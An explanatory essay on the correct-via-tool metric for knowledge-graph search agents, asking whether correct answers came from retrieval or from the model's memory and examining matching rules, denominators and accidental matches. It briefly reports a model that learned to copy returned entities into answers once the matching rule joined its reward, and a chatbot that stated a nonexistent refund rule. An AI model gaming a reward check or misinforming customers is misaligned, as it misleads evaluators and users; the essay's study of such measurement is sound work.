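# Did the answer come from retrieval or from memory? The correct-via-tool metric and its limits

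## What does it mean for an answer to come from retrieval?

A large language model generates text using billions of numerical weights that its developers fit to a very large body of text. The weights end up holding many facts, so a model can often answer a factual question without looking anything up. Developers also connect models to search tools, so that a model can look up facts before it answers. An answer from such a model may rest on what the tool returned, on what the weights already held, or on both, and it usually reads the same in all three cases. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) uses a measure called the correct-via-tool rate, which counts a correct answer as coming from the tool when it contains an entity that the tool returned. Whether that is accurate depends on what "came from the tool" means, and the phrase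 has at least three meanings.

### The basic terms

Parametric memory is the set of facts a model can produce from its trained weights (its parameters) without retrieving anything. For example, a model uses parametric memory when it completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" without being given a document.

A retrieval tool is a program that takes a request from the model and returns text. It may be a web search engine, an index of a company's documents, or a knowledge graph, which is a database of people, places and things joined by named relations. Sun and Kazakov gave their model four commands for moving around the knowledge graph Freebase and allowed it up to five rounds of calls per question.

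Suppose someone asks a model who designed the public library in Port Ansel, an invented town, and the correct answer is Ruth Okkonen. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt at the question: written reasoning, tool calls, tool responses and final answer. In this case, the model might write that local histories are a good place to look, then search for "Port Ansel library architect". The search could return a page with the sentence "Ruth Okkonen drew the plans in 1931", and the model would then answer "Ruth Okkonen".

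A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models, and the gold answer is the answer it counts as correct. Exact match (EM) is 1 when the final answer equals the gold answer after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. Normalisation removes differences of case, articles, punctuation and spacing, so "ruth okkonen." matches the gold answer "Ruth Okkonen" and scores 1. "It was Ruth Okkonen" scores 0, though a human marker would accept it. The score depends only on the wording of the final answer, not on any step before it.

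In a closed-book run, the tester puts the same question to a model with no tool and no retrieved text. If the model still names Okkonen, retrieval cannot explain that success. A single run is weak evidence, however, because models usually choose their words partly at random and may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Testers therefore often report pass@k, the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of k sampled attempts. If a model names Okkonen with probability 0.25 on each independent attempt, the probability that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.68, in four attempts and about 0.99 in sixteen. A high pass@16 means that the model can produce the answer, though it may still give a different one to a person who asks only once.

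### One question, four cases

We now give the model a search tool and vary whether it knows the architect and whether the search returns a page that names her. For simplicity, we assume that the model reads a good page correctly and that a useless page doesn't change the answer it would have given without searching.

| Case | In parametric memory? | In the retrieved text? | EM with the tool | EM in a closed-book run |
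|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and retrieved | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Known only | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Retrieved only | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | No | No | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy with the tool is the same in every case but the last, so two very different systems can get the same score. Suppose two agents each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, for a score of 60%. The first already knew all 60 answers and its searches found nothing useful, while the second knew none of them and found all 60 by searching. Without the search tool, the first would still score 60% and the second would score zero.

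A tester can identify the "known only" case from the trajectory, because Okkonen's name never appears in any tool response, and the "retrieved only" case from a closed-book run, because the model fails it. With both kinds of evidence, the tester can place each question in its row, but still can't tell what produced the answer in the "known and retrieved" row, where it was in both the model's memory and a tool response.

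The rows also treat knowing as yes or no, which is too simple. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried three prompt formats on each fact and counted it as known if any of them produced the right name or a close synonym. By this test, models of seven to eight billion parameters knew roughly half of the sampled names from Wikipedia. Testing with only one format would presumably have found fewer.

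The way a question is asked can greatly affect whether a model appears to know the answer. In a pilot for *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between tools and memory, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was allowed to answer "UNKNOWN" and did so on 104 of 107 questions. It then gave the verified answer to some of those questions after seeing an incorrect tool result. Even when each model had to give an answer before seeing the tool result, and both that answer and the tool's were wrong, the final answer was right in 0.7% to 5.3% of cases, depending on the model. Some questions classified as "neither" or "retrieved only" therefore belong under "known", but nobody can say exactly how many.

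### Present, used or needed

Someone who says that the answer came from the tool may be making any of three claims.

One is that the retrieved text contained the answer. Anyone with the trajectory can check this by searching the tool responses for Okkonen's name, and the correct-via-tool rate relies on this kind of check.

An answer can also come from retrieval in the sense that the retrieved text helped produce it. The trajectory is much less useful for establishing this. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may equally have had the answer in memory and then looked for a document that agreed. The answer and the citation would be the same in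 both cases.

Search agents often seem to retrieve evidence without using it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study and benchmark of search agents, counted a piece of answer-supporting evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within three rounds of being retrieved. By this measure, the four models analyzed used between 24.7% and 32.2% of such evidence. This count is rough, since a model can repeat a fact that doesn't affect its answer or act on a fact it never repeats. Still, miscounting alone probably doesn't explain why the share is so low.

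The remaining claim is that the model would have failed without the retrieved text. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to say what a glove in a street-food photograph was made of. The agent wrote and ran a short program before answering, but the program only reloaded and displayed the original photograph, without cropping or enlarging it. A model with no tools got the answer right on its first try. The paper concludes that calling a tool, getting missing information from it and being unable to answer without that information are separate matters, and that a trace of a tool call establishes only the first.

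The three claims are related, but they do not form a sequence in which each implies the one before. A page can contain the answer without the model using or needing it. The model can also use a page it did not need, as when it copies Okkonen's name from the page but would have recalled it anyway. And it can need a page that lacks the answer. For example, an article on the town's other buildings might narrow the candidates to one architect without linking her to the library. A test for presence gives the tool no credit in that case.

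### When either source would have been enough

Need looks like the most rigorous of the three claims, and it matches a long tradition in philosophy. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory is the best-known counterfactual account of causation, wrote that a cause makes "a difference from what would have happened without it". In the "known and retrieved" case, the model would still name Okkonen from memory without the page, and from the page without the memory. By this test neither source made a difference, even though the answer must have come from at least one of them.

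Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined because more than one cause was present and each would have sufficed alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) distinguishes this from preemption, which resembles it. In an example of preemption, two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him; the other sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire. The dictator would have died even without her shot, but she clearly killed him, because a chain of events runs from her shot to his death and no such chain runs from the other assassin. If both had fired and both bullets had struck at the same time, the death would have been symmetrically overdetermined. Lewis thought such cases were poor tests for a theory of causation because people have no clear judgement about them.

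A language model could be in either position. It may copy the name from the page without using its memory of Okkonen. The page is then the assassin who fired, and "the answer came from the tool" is true even though the model did not need the tool. Or the page and the memory may both contribute to the same answer at the same moment. Work from 2025, cited by Brink and colleagues, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It found that retrieved and remembered facts travel through largely separate parts of a model and coexist there, without one directly suppressing the other. If both contributed, "which one was it?" has no single answer for better instruments to find.

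Whether an answer depended on retrieval is less clear-cut when the model's answers vary by chance. Lewis later allowed for effects that are only probable, and held that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. Suppose the model names Okkonen in 25% of closed-book attempts and in 95% of attempts with the page. Some of its successes with the page would have happened anyway, and we can't tell which. Over many attempts, though, we can see that the page raises the success rate by 70 percentage points, so the model's need for the page is easier to establish as a rate than for a single answer.

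### What produced an answer and what backs it up

The discussion so far has been about where an answer comes from. Whether a source supports the answer is a separate question, but the word "attribution" is used for both. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) names and defines the two senses separately.

Corroborative attribution means that a source supports a statement. The score is 1 if the source corroborates the statement and 0 if it does not. Corroborating can mean containing the same words, paraphrasing the statement, or logically entailing it. The definition does not involve the model, so the local history would support the sentence about the library equally well if another model had produced it.

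Contributive attribution scores a source from 0 to 1 on how important it was to a particular model's output, compared with what would have happened without it. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, a model states the diameter of the moon as "3,475 kilometers". A training document contributed to this answer if a model trained without it would have said "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model would have said "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim in other units. The main definition covers only training documents. An appendix extends it to text in the prompt, including retrieved documents, by comparing the output with what the model would have produced without that text.

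Put that way, contributive attribution is close to need, and overdetermination causes the same problem for it. A model that can produce Okkonen's name from memory gives the same output without the page about the library, so the page scores 0. Worledge and colleagues also describe a version based on the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the answer. If the page raises the probability of "Ruth Okkonen" from 0.6 to 0.99, the most likely answer stays the same, but the loss falls from about 0.51 to 0.01. The loss version therefore detects a contribution that comparing outputs would miss.

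Brink and colleagues applied the term to the choice between retrieved text and parametric memory, and tried to identify the dominant source of each answer. To get examples whose labels were certain, they deleted the key name from a passage when the model could already supply it from memory and left the name in when the model could not. This produces "known only" and "retrieved only" cases and excludes "known and retrieved" cases, where calling one source dominant is hardest to justify.

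A citation needs both kinds of attribution to accurately show where an answer came from. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

### Why the origin of a correct answer matters

Where a correct answer came from matters when judging a search agent, because the score is supposed to predict how the agent will do on questions whose answers it does not know. *LiveBrowseComp* describes agents that think of a likely answer first and then search for confirmation. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research, one model could answer 44.5% of the questions without tools. An agent that searches this way may well retrieve a page that contains and supports the right answer. That shows it can check a guess, which is a useful skill, but not that it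 can find an answer it does not already know.

Retrieval and memory give different answers when a fact changes after training. Suppose Port Ansel replaces its library a year after the model's training ends. An agent that searches and reads will name the new architect, while one that relies on memory will still name Okkonen. A test written before the change could not have told them apart. Some benchmark designers therefore write questions about recent events. Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on a fact published in the 90 days before its construction. The benchmark leaves out widely reported events because later updates can put those into a model's weights within days. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) has 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, from an automated process that can retire old questions and write new ones.

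Whether an answer came from retrieval matters most directly to users. Brink and colleagues open with the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer that he had 90 days to claim a reduced fare for travel to a funeral. No such rule existed, and the airline was liable for the misinformation. Checking whether a policy page supported the answer would have caught that error. It would not catch a chatbot that states the current rule correctly from memory and attaches a link to the right page. A customer who follows the link will see that the page matches the answer and reasonably conclude that the chatbot reads the policy before answering. When the airline changes the rule and updates the page, the chatbot may keep giving the old answer.

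## How does the correct-via-tool metric label an answer?

Sun and Kazakov label each answer with a program that compares the final answer with the gold answer, then searches the tool responses in the trajectory for an entity whose name also appears in the final answer. This requires no second run without the tool and no human marker, so it is easy to apply to thousands of answers. The meaning of the resulting percentage depends on how the program makes these two comparisons.

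### The questions, the graph and the four commands

Sun and Kazakov trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Different scoring rules produced different versions of the model, and each version answered the 3,531 test questions of Complex WebQuestions.

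The questions in this benchmark combine facts from Freebase. *CoG* (2026), a paper on another system for answering such questions, lists four types: composition, conjunction, comparative and superlative. "Where was the architect of the Port Ansel library born?" would be a composition question, because one has to find the architect first. Each step from one entity to the next is called a hop. According to *Enrich-on-Graph* (2025), which used the same benchmark, about 41% of the questions need one hop, 38% need two and 21% need three or four.

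Freebase holds each fact as a triple: a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents KG-R1, a separate system with the same four commands as Sun and Kazakov's, and defines them like this:

- `get_tail_relations(e)` returns the relations that lead out of entity e.
- `get_head_relations(e)` returns the relations that lead into e.
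- `get_tail_entities(e, r)` returns the entities that relation r leads to from e.
- `get_head_entities(r, e)` returns the entities from which r leads to e.

One of that paper's examples is a question about the capital of the US state whose largest city is Chicago. The agent can ask for the tail entities of Chicago and `located_in_state`, which gives Illinois. The graph stores the `capital_of` fact with Springfield as the head and Illinois as the tail, so the agent then asks for the head entities of `capital_of` and Illinois, and gets Springfield.

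An agent also has to find out the relations' exact names, since a call doesn't work without them. In Sun and Kazakov's setting, a call with the wrong entity or relation returns an empty list and no explanation. Their most accurate seven-billion-parameter model made an average of three calls per question, with a limit of five rounds. They call it self-distilled because they fine-tuned it on successful attempts by an earlier version of the same model before another round of reinforcement learning.

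### From trajectory to label

The program puts each trajectory in one of seven categories, depending on whether the answer is correct and what happened before it. The last column shows how many of the self-distilled model's 3,531 trajectories fell into each.

| Category | Final answer | Condition | Self-distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-no-tool | Correct | No tool call | 0 |
| Correct-via-tool | Correct | At least one call, and a returned entity appears in the answer | 205 |
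| Correct-via-memory | Correct | At least one call, and no returned entity appears in the answer | 1,203 |
| Wrong-no-tool | Wrong | No tool call | 0 |
| Tool-misuse | Wrong | At least one invalid call | 165 |
| KG-incomplete | Wrong | Calls all valid, but every response empty or unrelated to the part of the graph around the gold answer | 818 |
| Wrong-answer | Wrong | Anything else | 1,140 |

Sun and Kazakov omit correct-no-tool from their table, describing it as close to zero. For this model it must be exactly zero, because the other six counts add up to the total of 3,531.

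Suppose Freebase had an entry for the Port Ansel library, and a model is asked who designed it. If the model writes that it remembers the library and answers "Ruth Okkonen" straight away, the label is correct-no-tool.

In a correct-via-tool trajectory, the model might query the relations that lead out of the library and get a list that includes `architect`. It then queries the tail entities for the library and `architect`, gets "Ruth Okkonen", and answers with that name.

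In a correct-via-memory trajectory, the model might skip the list of relations and guess `designed_by`. That relation doesn't exist in the graph, so the tool returns an empty list. The model answers "Ruth Okkonen" anyway. It called the tool and answered correctly, but the tool's response didn't contain the answer.

Some of the category names imply more than the program checks. "KG-incomplete" suggests that the graph lacks the necessary fact, but Sun and Kazakov found that 99.5% of the benchmark's questions were solvable within two hops, so most trajectories in this category must have missed facts that the graph did contain. The program labels an answer "correct-via-memory" if it is correct, follows a tool call and has no match, without testing whether the model knows the answer. To study that, Sun and Kazakov separately divided the questions by whether the model could answer them before training.

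Because of the order of its conditions, the program labels a wrong trajectory tool-misuse if any call was invalid, even if another call returned the gold answer. For correct answers, the validity of the calls doesn't affect the label.

The metric also requires an exact match, so the tool gets no credit when the model adds words to the gold answer, even if the tool returned that answer. The self-distilled model scored 40.0% on exact match and 49.5% on a looser measure that accepts any answer containing the gold answer, which means it added words to the gold answer in nearly a tenth of the trajectories.

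### What a match establishes

For N questions, the correct-via-tool rate is

CvT = (1/N) × Σᵢ Cᵢ × Mᵢ

Cᵢ is 1 if the final answer to question i equals the gold answer, and 0 otherwise. Mᵢ is 1 if at least one entity that the tool returned for question i appears verbatim in the final answer, and 0 otherwise. A question counts toward the total only when both are 1.

The second condition, Mᵢ, tests whether what the tool returned appears in the final answer. Mᵢ only matters when Cᵢ is 1, and in that case the final answer and the gold answer are the same text. Replacing "appears in the final answer" with "appears in the gold answer" would therefore not change any label. For a correct answer, the match tests whether the tool returned the gold answer or a piece of it.

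The calculation doesn't examine what the model did with the tool's response. Suppose two models both receive "Ruth Okkonen" from the tool and both answer "Ruth Okkonen". One writes in its reasoning that the graph names her as the architect. The other writes that it already remembered her and would have given the same answer without searching. Both trajectories are labeled correct-via-tool because the reasoning doesn't affect the label. A match is therefore evidence that the answer was in the tool's response, but not that the model used or needed it.

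KG-R1's training reward includes a very similar test, which explicitly compares the retrieved information with the gold answer. The retrieval score is 1 if any gold entity appears anywhere in the retrieved information, and 0 otherwise. A separate part of the reward measures whether the answer was correct. Multiplying the two scores would give something close to CvT.

One difference is that CvT accepts a returned name that is only part of the gold answer. If the gold answer is "Port Ansel Public Library" and the tool returns only the town, "Port Ansel", CvT credits the tool. It does not accept a returned name that contains the gold answer plus extra words. If the graph lists the architect as "Ruth Okkonen Halvorsen" and the gold answer is "Ruth Okkonen", there is no match.

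The two tests can also differ on questions with several correct answers, which *Enrich-on-Graph* puts at 29.4% of the benchmark. If two architects designed the library, the model might answer "Ruth Okkonen" after a search that returned only her partner's name. KG-R1 would give a score of 1, because the retrieved text contained a gold entity. CvT would give no credit, because the partner's name is not in the answer. Sun and Kazakov's formula has a single gold answer for each question, and their written rules do not explain how the program handles more than one.

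Calls to two of the four commands can never earn credit, because those commands return only relations and the match counts only entities. For example, a model that looks up the relations of the Port Ansel library learns that the graph records an architect, which may help it decide what to do next. The call earns no credit because the response contains the relation `architect` but not Okkonen's name.

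This has a large effect on the score of one of Sun and Kazakov's models, which made one call per question. They report that 100% of those calls were `get_tail_relations`. The model reached 32.5% exact match, but only one of its 3,531 trajectories was correct-via-tool. That command made a rate near zero inevitable, whatever the model did with the lists of relations. Strictly, there should have been no matches at all, so the 100% may be rounded, or the program may sometimes compare relation names with the answer as well.

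Other responses contain entities that cannot match. *Multi-hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models* (2024) describes Freebase's compound value types, intermediate nodes that tie several entities together and can never be the final answer. A node for a term of office, for example, might connect a person, a post and two dates. An agent that reaches such a node has to make another call to get to the person, and only that call can earn credit. (Freebase's usual abbreviation for these nodes is CVT, which has nothing to do with the metric.)

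### Names, identifiers and spelling

Freebase identifies each entity by a short code. In an example from *Multi-hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models*, `m.06w2sn5` stands for Justin Bieber. A person would answer a question about him with his name, so a program has to turn the code into a name before it can match a correct answer.

Implementations differ in which names they use for an entity. *CoG* queries the graph for an entity's main name and its aliases, while the code repository for *KG-R1* uses a table that pairs each entity's code with one readable name. The choice can change the score. If the graph's main name for a building is "Port Ansel Free Library" and the gold answer is "Port Ansel Public Library", a program that checks only the main name finds no match, but one that also checks aliases may find one.

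Sun and Kazakov describe the entities in their interface as opaque machine IDs. But they also describe a model that learned to copy returned entities into its answers when the matching rule became part of its reward, which suggests that the model could see names. Their written rules do not specify where IDs are converted to names, and they refer to a script released with the paper for the full implementation. If the model saw only IDs and the labelling program translated them afterwards, an answer could be labelled correct-via-tool because it matched a name that the model never saw in the tool's output.

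The rules also do not specify whether an entity's name is normalised. They define the final answer as the text after normalisation and require a returned entity to appear in it verbatim. If the program lower-cases only the answer, "Ruth Okkonen" in the tool response will not match "ruth okkonen" in the answer, and the names of most people and places will fail in the same way. The 205 matches make it less likely that the program works this way but do not rule it out, since a name made up of digits or lower-case letters would still match.

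Comparing entities instead of strings would avoid part of the problem. KG-R1 normalises the final answer, removes duplicates and then identifies the graph entities it refers to. This method could treat "R. Okkonen" and "Ruth Okkonen" as the same person if it resolved both names correctly.

### Why the rate needs two denominators

The self-distilled model had 205 correct-via-tool trajectories. That is 5.8% of the 3,531 questions, the figure Sun and Kazakov report as CvT. The model answered 205 + 1,203 = 1,408 questions correctly, so these trajectories make up 14.6% of its correct answers.

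CvT is accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers with a match. For this model, that is 0.399 × 0.146 = 0.058, or 5.8%. The tool returned the answer in about one in seven correct cases, but a reader may mistake the 5.8% for that share and conclude that it was about one in seventeen.

The 14.6% alone doesn't show how often the model is right. An agent that answered only ten of the 3,531 questions correctly, nine of them with a match, would score 90% by that measure, but its CvT would be about 0.25%.

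Both figures together also show why CvT differs between two models. The earlier version, whose successful attempts were used to train the self-distilled model, had 133 correct-via-tool and 1,218 correct-via-memory trajectories.

| | Earlier version | Self-distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 38.3% | 39.9% |
| Correct-via-tool, as a share of correct answers | 9.8% | 14.6% |
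| Correct-via-tool, as a share of all questions (CvT) | 3.8% | 5.8% |

CvT rose by roughly half, while accuracy hardly changed. Almost all of the increase came about because a larger share of correct answers had a match. CvT would have risen by the same amount if accuracy had risen by half and the share with a match had stayed the same.

The 39.9% here is slightly below the model's exact-match score of 40.0% that Sun and Kazakov report. They explain that four answers passed their strict comparison but failed the normalised one that the labelling program uses. This is odd, because normalisation should make matching easier. The discrepancy barely changes the percentages, but it shows that the paper's programs do not all compare answers in the same way.

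Both percentages also depend on which questions happened to be in the test set. A Wilson interval gives a range of underlying rates that are reasonably consistent with an observed share. For a share p of n cases, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval is 5.1% to 6.6% for 205 of 3,531 questions, and 12.8% to 16.5% for 205 of 1,408 correct answers. It is useful here because correct-via-tool rates are often close to zero, where the simpler method of adding and subtracting a margin around p can give impossible values. For the model with one match in 3,531, that method gives a lower limit below zero, while the Wilson interval runs from about 0.005% to 0.16%.

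These intervals account only for chance in which questions were chosen. If the program misses matches because of spelling differences, or counts a town's name inside a library's name as a match, testing more questions will narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

### A gap between training and test

Sun and Kazakov used almost the same rule again to select training data for the self-distilled model, with a very different result. They ran the earlier version on all 27,639 training questions in the benchmark and kept a trajectory only if the answer matched the gold answer exactly, at least one call returned an entity that appeared in the final answer, and the answer was in a valid format. The first two conditions define correct-via-tool, and the third can only reduce the number kept.

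The filter kept 14,082 trajectories, or 50.9%. On the test questions, the same version of the model had a CvT of 3.77%. At that rate, the filter would have kept about 1,040 trajectories, but it kept more than thirteen times as many. Sun and Kazakov do not explain the difference.

The model's higher accuracy on questions it had already been trained on probably explains some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Even if the model had answered every training question correctly, 50.9% of its correct answers would have contained a match, compared with 9.8% on the test. If it answered fewer correctly, that share must have been even higher. Something other than accuracy therefore made the share of correct answers with a match at least five times as high on the training questions as on the test.

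The model may have learned which calls work for particular training questions. Before reinforcement learning, Sun and Kazakov fine-tuned it on 5,000 example trajectories built from the training questions and the correct graph path for each. A model that remembers those paths could retrieve many training answers and still struggle to find answers to new questions. In that case both percentages could be right, and the test figure would better indicate how the model handles unfamiliar questions.

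The two programs may also apply the rule differently. For example, the filter might compare names in their original form, while the labelling program compares a lower-case answer with capitalised names and misses most matches. The reported CvT would then be far too low for every model in the paper.

Or the filter may have been looser than its description. If it accepted any correct answer that followed a non-empty tool response, it could have kept 50.9% of trajectories even if training accuracy was only slightly higher than that. The model's test accuracy was 38.3%, and a gap of about thirteen points between training and test questions would not be surprising. Many of the 14,082 trajectories would then contain no match.

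The self-distilled model's later behaviour fits more than one of these explanations. If the filter worked as described, every trajectory in that fine-tuning set contained a match, yet only 14.6% of the model's correct test answers did. The filter may have let unmatched trajectories through, the labelling program may miss matches, or the model may have learned to retrieve answers only for questions it had seen. The further reinforcement learning may also have changed the model's behaviour.

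Running the labelling program on the 14,082 saved trajectories would distinguish between some of these possibilities. If it labels nearly all of them correct-via-tool, the two programs' labels match, and the difference lies in how the model behaves on training and test questions. If it labels most of them correct-via-memory, the programs' labels conflict, and someone would have to read a sample of the trajectories to see which program is wrong.

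## Does a match show that the model used what it retrieved?

A match shows at most that the tool returned the answer, or part of it. Even a program that handled every spelling correctly would therefore credit the tool for some answers that the model produced without using the retrieved text. This can happen in several ways, most of which become more likely as the tool returns more text.

### How the tool gets credit it has not earned

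The simplest case is a model that already knows the answer, looks it up anyway and gets it back.

How often this happens depends on whether the model searches for things it already knows. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions with widely known answers and 200 about news from after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on about 1% of the well-known questions and at least 90% of the news questions. Agents like these would rarely earn credit for retrieving common knowledge. The difference in search rates may come partly from the wording, because 58% of the news questions contained a date or a word such as "recent", compared with one of the 200 well-known questions. The test also left out facts that a model recalls only some of the time, for which the decision to search is harder.

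Other systems search much more freely. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that models averaged 0.620 searches per question, when stopping as soon as they had the correct answer would have taken an average of 0.364. Training can make this worse. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a reward for correct answers alone, and by step 50 it almost never answered without searching. Sun and Kazakov's self-distilled model called the tool on every test question, so it must have looked up some things it already knew.

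A match can also come from text that doesn't support the answer. Suppose the question is where the library's architect was born, and the gold answer is "Port Ansel". The model queries the graph for the library's location, gets "Port Ansel", and gives that as a guess at the architect's birthplace. The tool returned the name only as the library's location, but the matching rule still counts a match because it ignores the relation that led to the name.

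The rule also credits a returned name that is only part of a longer answer, such as "Port Ansel" when the answer is "Port Ansel Public Library". Sun and Kazakov's written rule does not require the name to be a separate word, so "Niger" also matches the gold answer "Nigeria". Matching only whole words would prevent the "Niger" match but not the "Port Ansel" one.

Long lists produce matches by chance. Suppose the model queries the graph for everyone born in Port Ansel and the graph returns 300 people. Okkonen may well be among them, but nothing in the list identifies her as the architect. If she is on the list and the model names her from memory, the metric still counts the answer as correct via the tool.

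Each additional call is another chance for an accidental match. If each call had an independent 5% chance of returning the answer by accident, the probability that at least one of three calls did so would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. That is close to the 14.6% of the self-distilled model's correct answers that had a match. The 5% is only an illustration, and the real rate may be far lower, but even a small rate per call could account for many of the matches.

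A tester could estimate the rate of accidental matches by comparing each correct answer with the tool responses to a different question. The estimate would probably be too low, because a list of people from Port Ansel is more likely to contain Okkonen by accident than a list of Brazilian footballers is. The tester should at least choose a question on a similar topic.

### From short lists to full web pages

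The graph returns lists of names, while a search engine returns ordinary text, and usually far more of it. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied six agents whose search tool returned five passages at a time, each up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The median number of searches per question ranged from 14 to 33 across the agents. At those medians, the search results could total up to 14 × 5 × 512 = 35,840 tokens for the agent that searched least and 84,480 for the one that searched most, including any repeated passages.

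Text of that length contains many names, places and years. A match on a rare name such as "Ruth Okkonen" is still some evidence that the agent found a relevant page, because few other pages would mention her. But an answer such as "1931" or "Idaho" may well appear in the text whatever the agent was searching for.

A match is also weaker evidence that the model used what it retrieved when an agent tries one candidate after another. One question that Liu and colleagues examined gave several clues to a state, Idaho, and the gold answer was "Mountain Bluebird". The open model Kimi K2.6 worked through a series of states and capitals, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, and tested each against the clues. If the question had asked for the state itself, a match would have meant little, because the agent was retrieving text about one state after another.

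Stricter tests can remove many accidental matches. Liu and colleagues used a benchmark in which people had marked the documents sufficient to derive each answer, and they checked whether an agent had retrieved any of those documents. This works for a fixed collection like theirs, which had about 100,000 documents, but nobody can mark the whole web in advance. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of retrieval from long visual documents, uses a model to judge whether a passage or image states a fact by itself, "with the same entity and the same value(s)". That test should reject a page that mentions Port Ansel only as the library's location, but it would still accept a page that correctly names the architect's birthplace, even if the answering model ignored that page.

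### How many credited answers could the base model already give?

Sun and Kazakov's results can be used to estimate how often the tool got credit for an answer the model could have recalled. They divided the test questions by whether the base model, before they trained it, answered correctly at least once in ten tries. It did for 975 questions, which they call "parametric-recoverable", and failed all ten tries on the other 2,556.

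The self-distilled model's CvT was 10.05% on the 975 questions and 4.19% on the other 2,556. That is about 98 and 107 answers, which together account for all 205 of its correct-via-tool answers. Nearly half of them were therefore to questions the base model could answer.

The same calculation works for the earlier version of the model and for the number of correct answers:

| | Base model right at least once (975 questions) | Base model never right (2,556 questions) |
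|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, correct | 713 | 641 |
| Earlier version, correct with a match | 57 | 76 |
| Self-distilled model, correct | 725 | 687 |
| Self-distilled model, correct with a match | 98 | 107 |

(The totals for correct answers are three or four higher than those from the labelling program, because these figures use the paper's other exact-match comparison.)

The model could produce the 98 answers from memory, but this doesn't show that it did so when it had the tool. An answer counted as reachable if the model gave it at least once in ten tries, and a model that names Okkonen only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing that test. For such a question, the graph may have made an occasional correct answer reliable. The model may also have copied a name from the graph that it could have recalled.

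The division also doesn't prove that the model couldn't have given the other 107 answers from memory. A model that answers correctly 5% of the time will fail ten times in a row on about 60% of such questions. Training can also change which questions a model can answer from memory. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the share of questions that the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. They used a different agent and different questions, but Sun and Kazakov also trained their model on questions from the benchmark they tested it on, so it may have learned some answers that the base model lacked.

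In the table, CvT was more than twice as high on the 975 questions as on the others, but mainly because the model got far more of them right. Of its correct answers, 13.5% had a match on the 975 questions and 15.6% on the others. If a match were a good sign that the model needed the tool, we would expect a much larger share of matches on the questions that the base model could never answer. The difference of two percentage points is small enough to be chance.

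The real difference could be larger than the one observed, because facts that a model remembers are often about well-known people and places, which may also be easier to find in the graph. The model might then retrieve more answers on the 975 questions even though it needed them less.

The change from one version to the next fits less well with the idea that CvT measures what the tool adds. The self-distilled model had 58 more correct answers than the earlier version, 46 of them on questions the base model never got right. It also had 72 more matches, but only 31 were on those questions. The other 41 were on questions the base model could already answer, where the number of correct answers rose by just 12. More than half of the rise in CvT therefore came from questions where the model's accuracy had barely changed. All these figures are net changes, so there could have been larger gains and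 losses that partly cancelled out.

### When memory produces the match

The model's memory often influences what the tool returns, because it affects what the model chooses to search for. The examples so far have left this out and treated memory and the tool as separate sources that may happen to agree.

Suppose a model with a web search tool guesses from memory that Ruth Okkonen designed the library. It searches for "Ruth Okkonen Port Ansel library architect" and gets a page about her. Her name is in the tool's response largely because the model put it in the query. If the model had guessed "Edvard Lind", it would probably have found a page about Lind, but CvT would not count that match because Lind is the wrong answer. When the guess is correct, CvT credits the tool for a match that the model's memory helped to produce.

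Sun and Kazakov's graph offers some protection from this. If the model queries the graph for what Okkonen designed, the graph returns the library, and the rule counts only returned entities. To get a match, the model would have to query the library and get Okkonen back. It could still use its memory to choose that query, for example by looking for an `architect` relation, but naming her wouldn't make the tool return her name. A web page, by contrast, will usually repeat the words in the query.

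Research on query expansion gives some idea of how much a search benefits from knowledge. In this method, a model writes a passage that might answer the query, and the system searches with both the passage and the original query. The passage is supposed to help even if its details are invented, because it resembles the documents the system should find.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, questioned that assumption. They had seven models write passages for claims from three fact-checking benchmarks and checked whether each passage contained a sentence that followed from the gold evidence. If it did, the model probably already knew the evidence.

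On FEVER, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia, a keyword search with no query expansion found 31% of the gold evidence in its top five results. When GPT-4o-mini expanded the queries by writing passages, 75.8% of those passages already contained something that followed from the gold evidence. The search found 40.5% of the evidence for claims with such passages and 23.8% for the rest. Expansion therefore seems to have helped when the model could supply relevant facts from memory and to have hurt otherwise.

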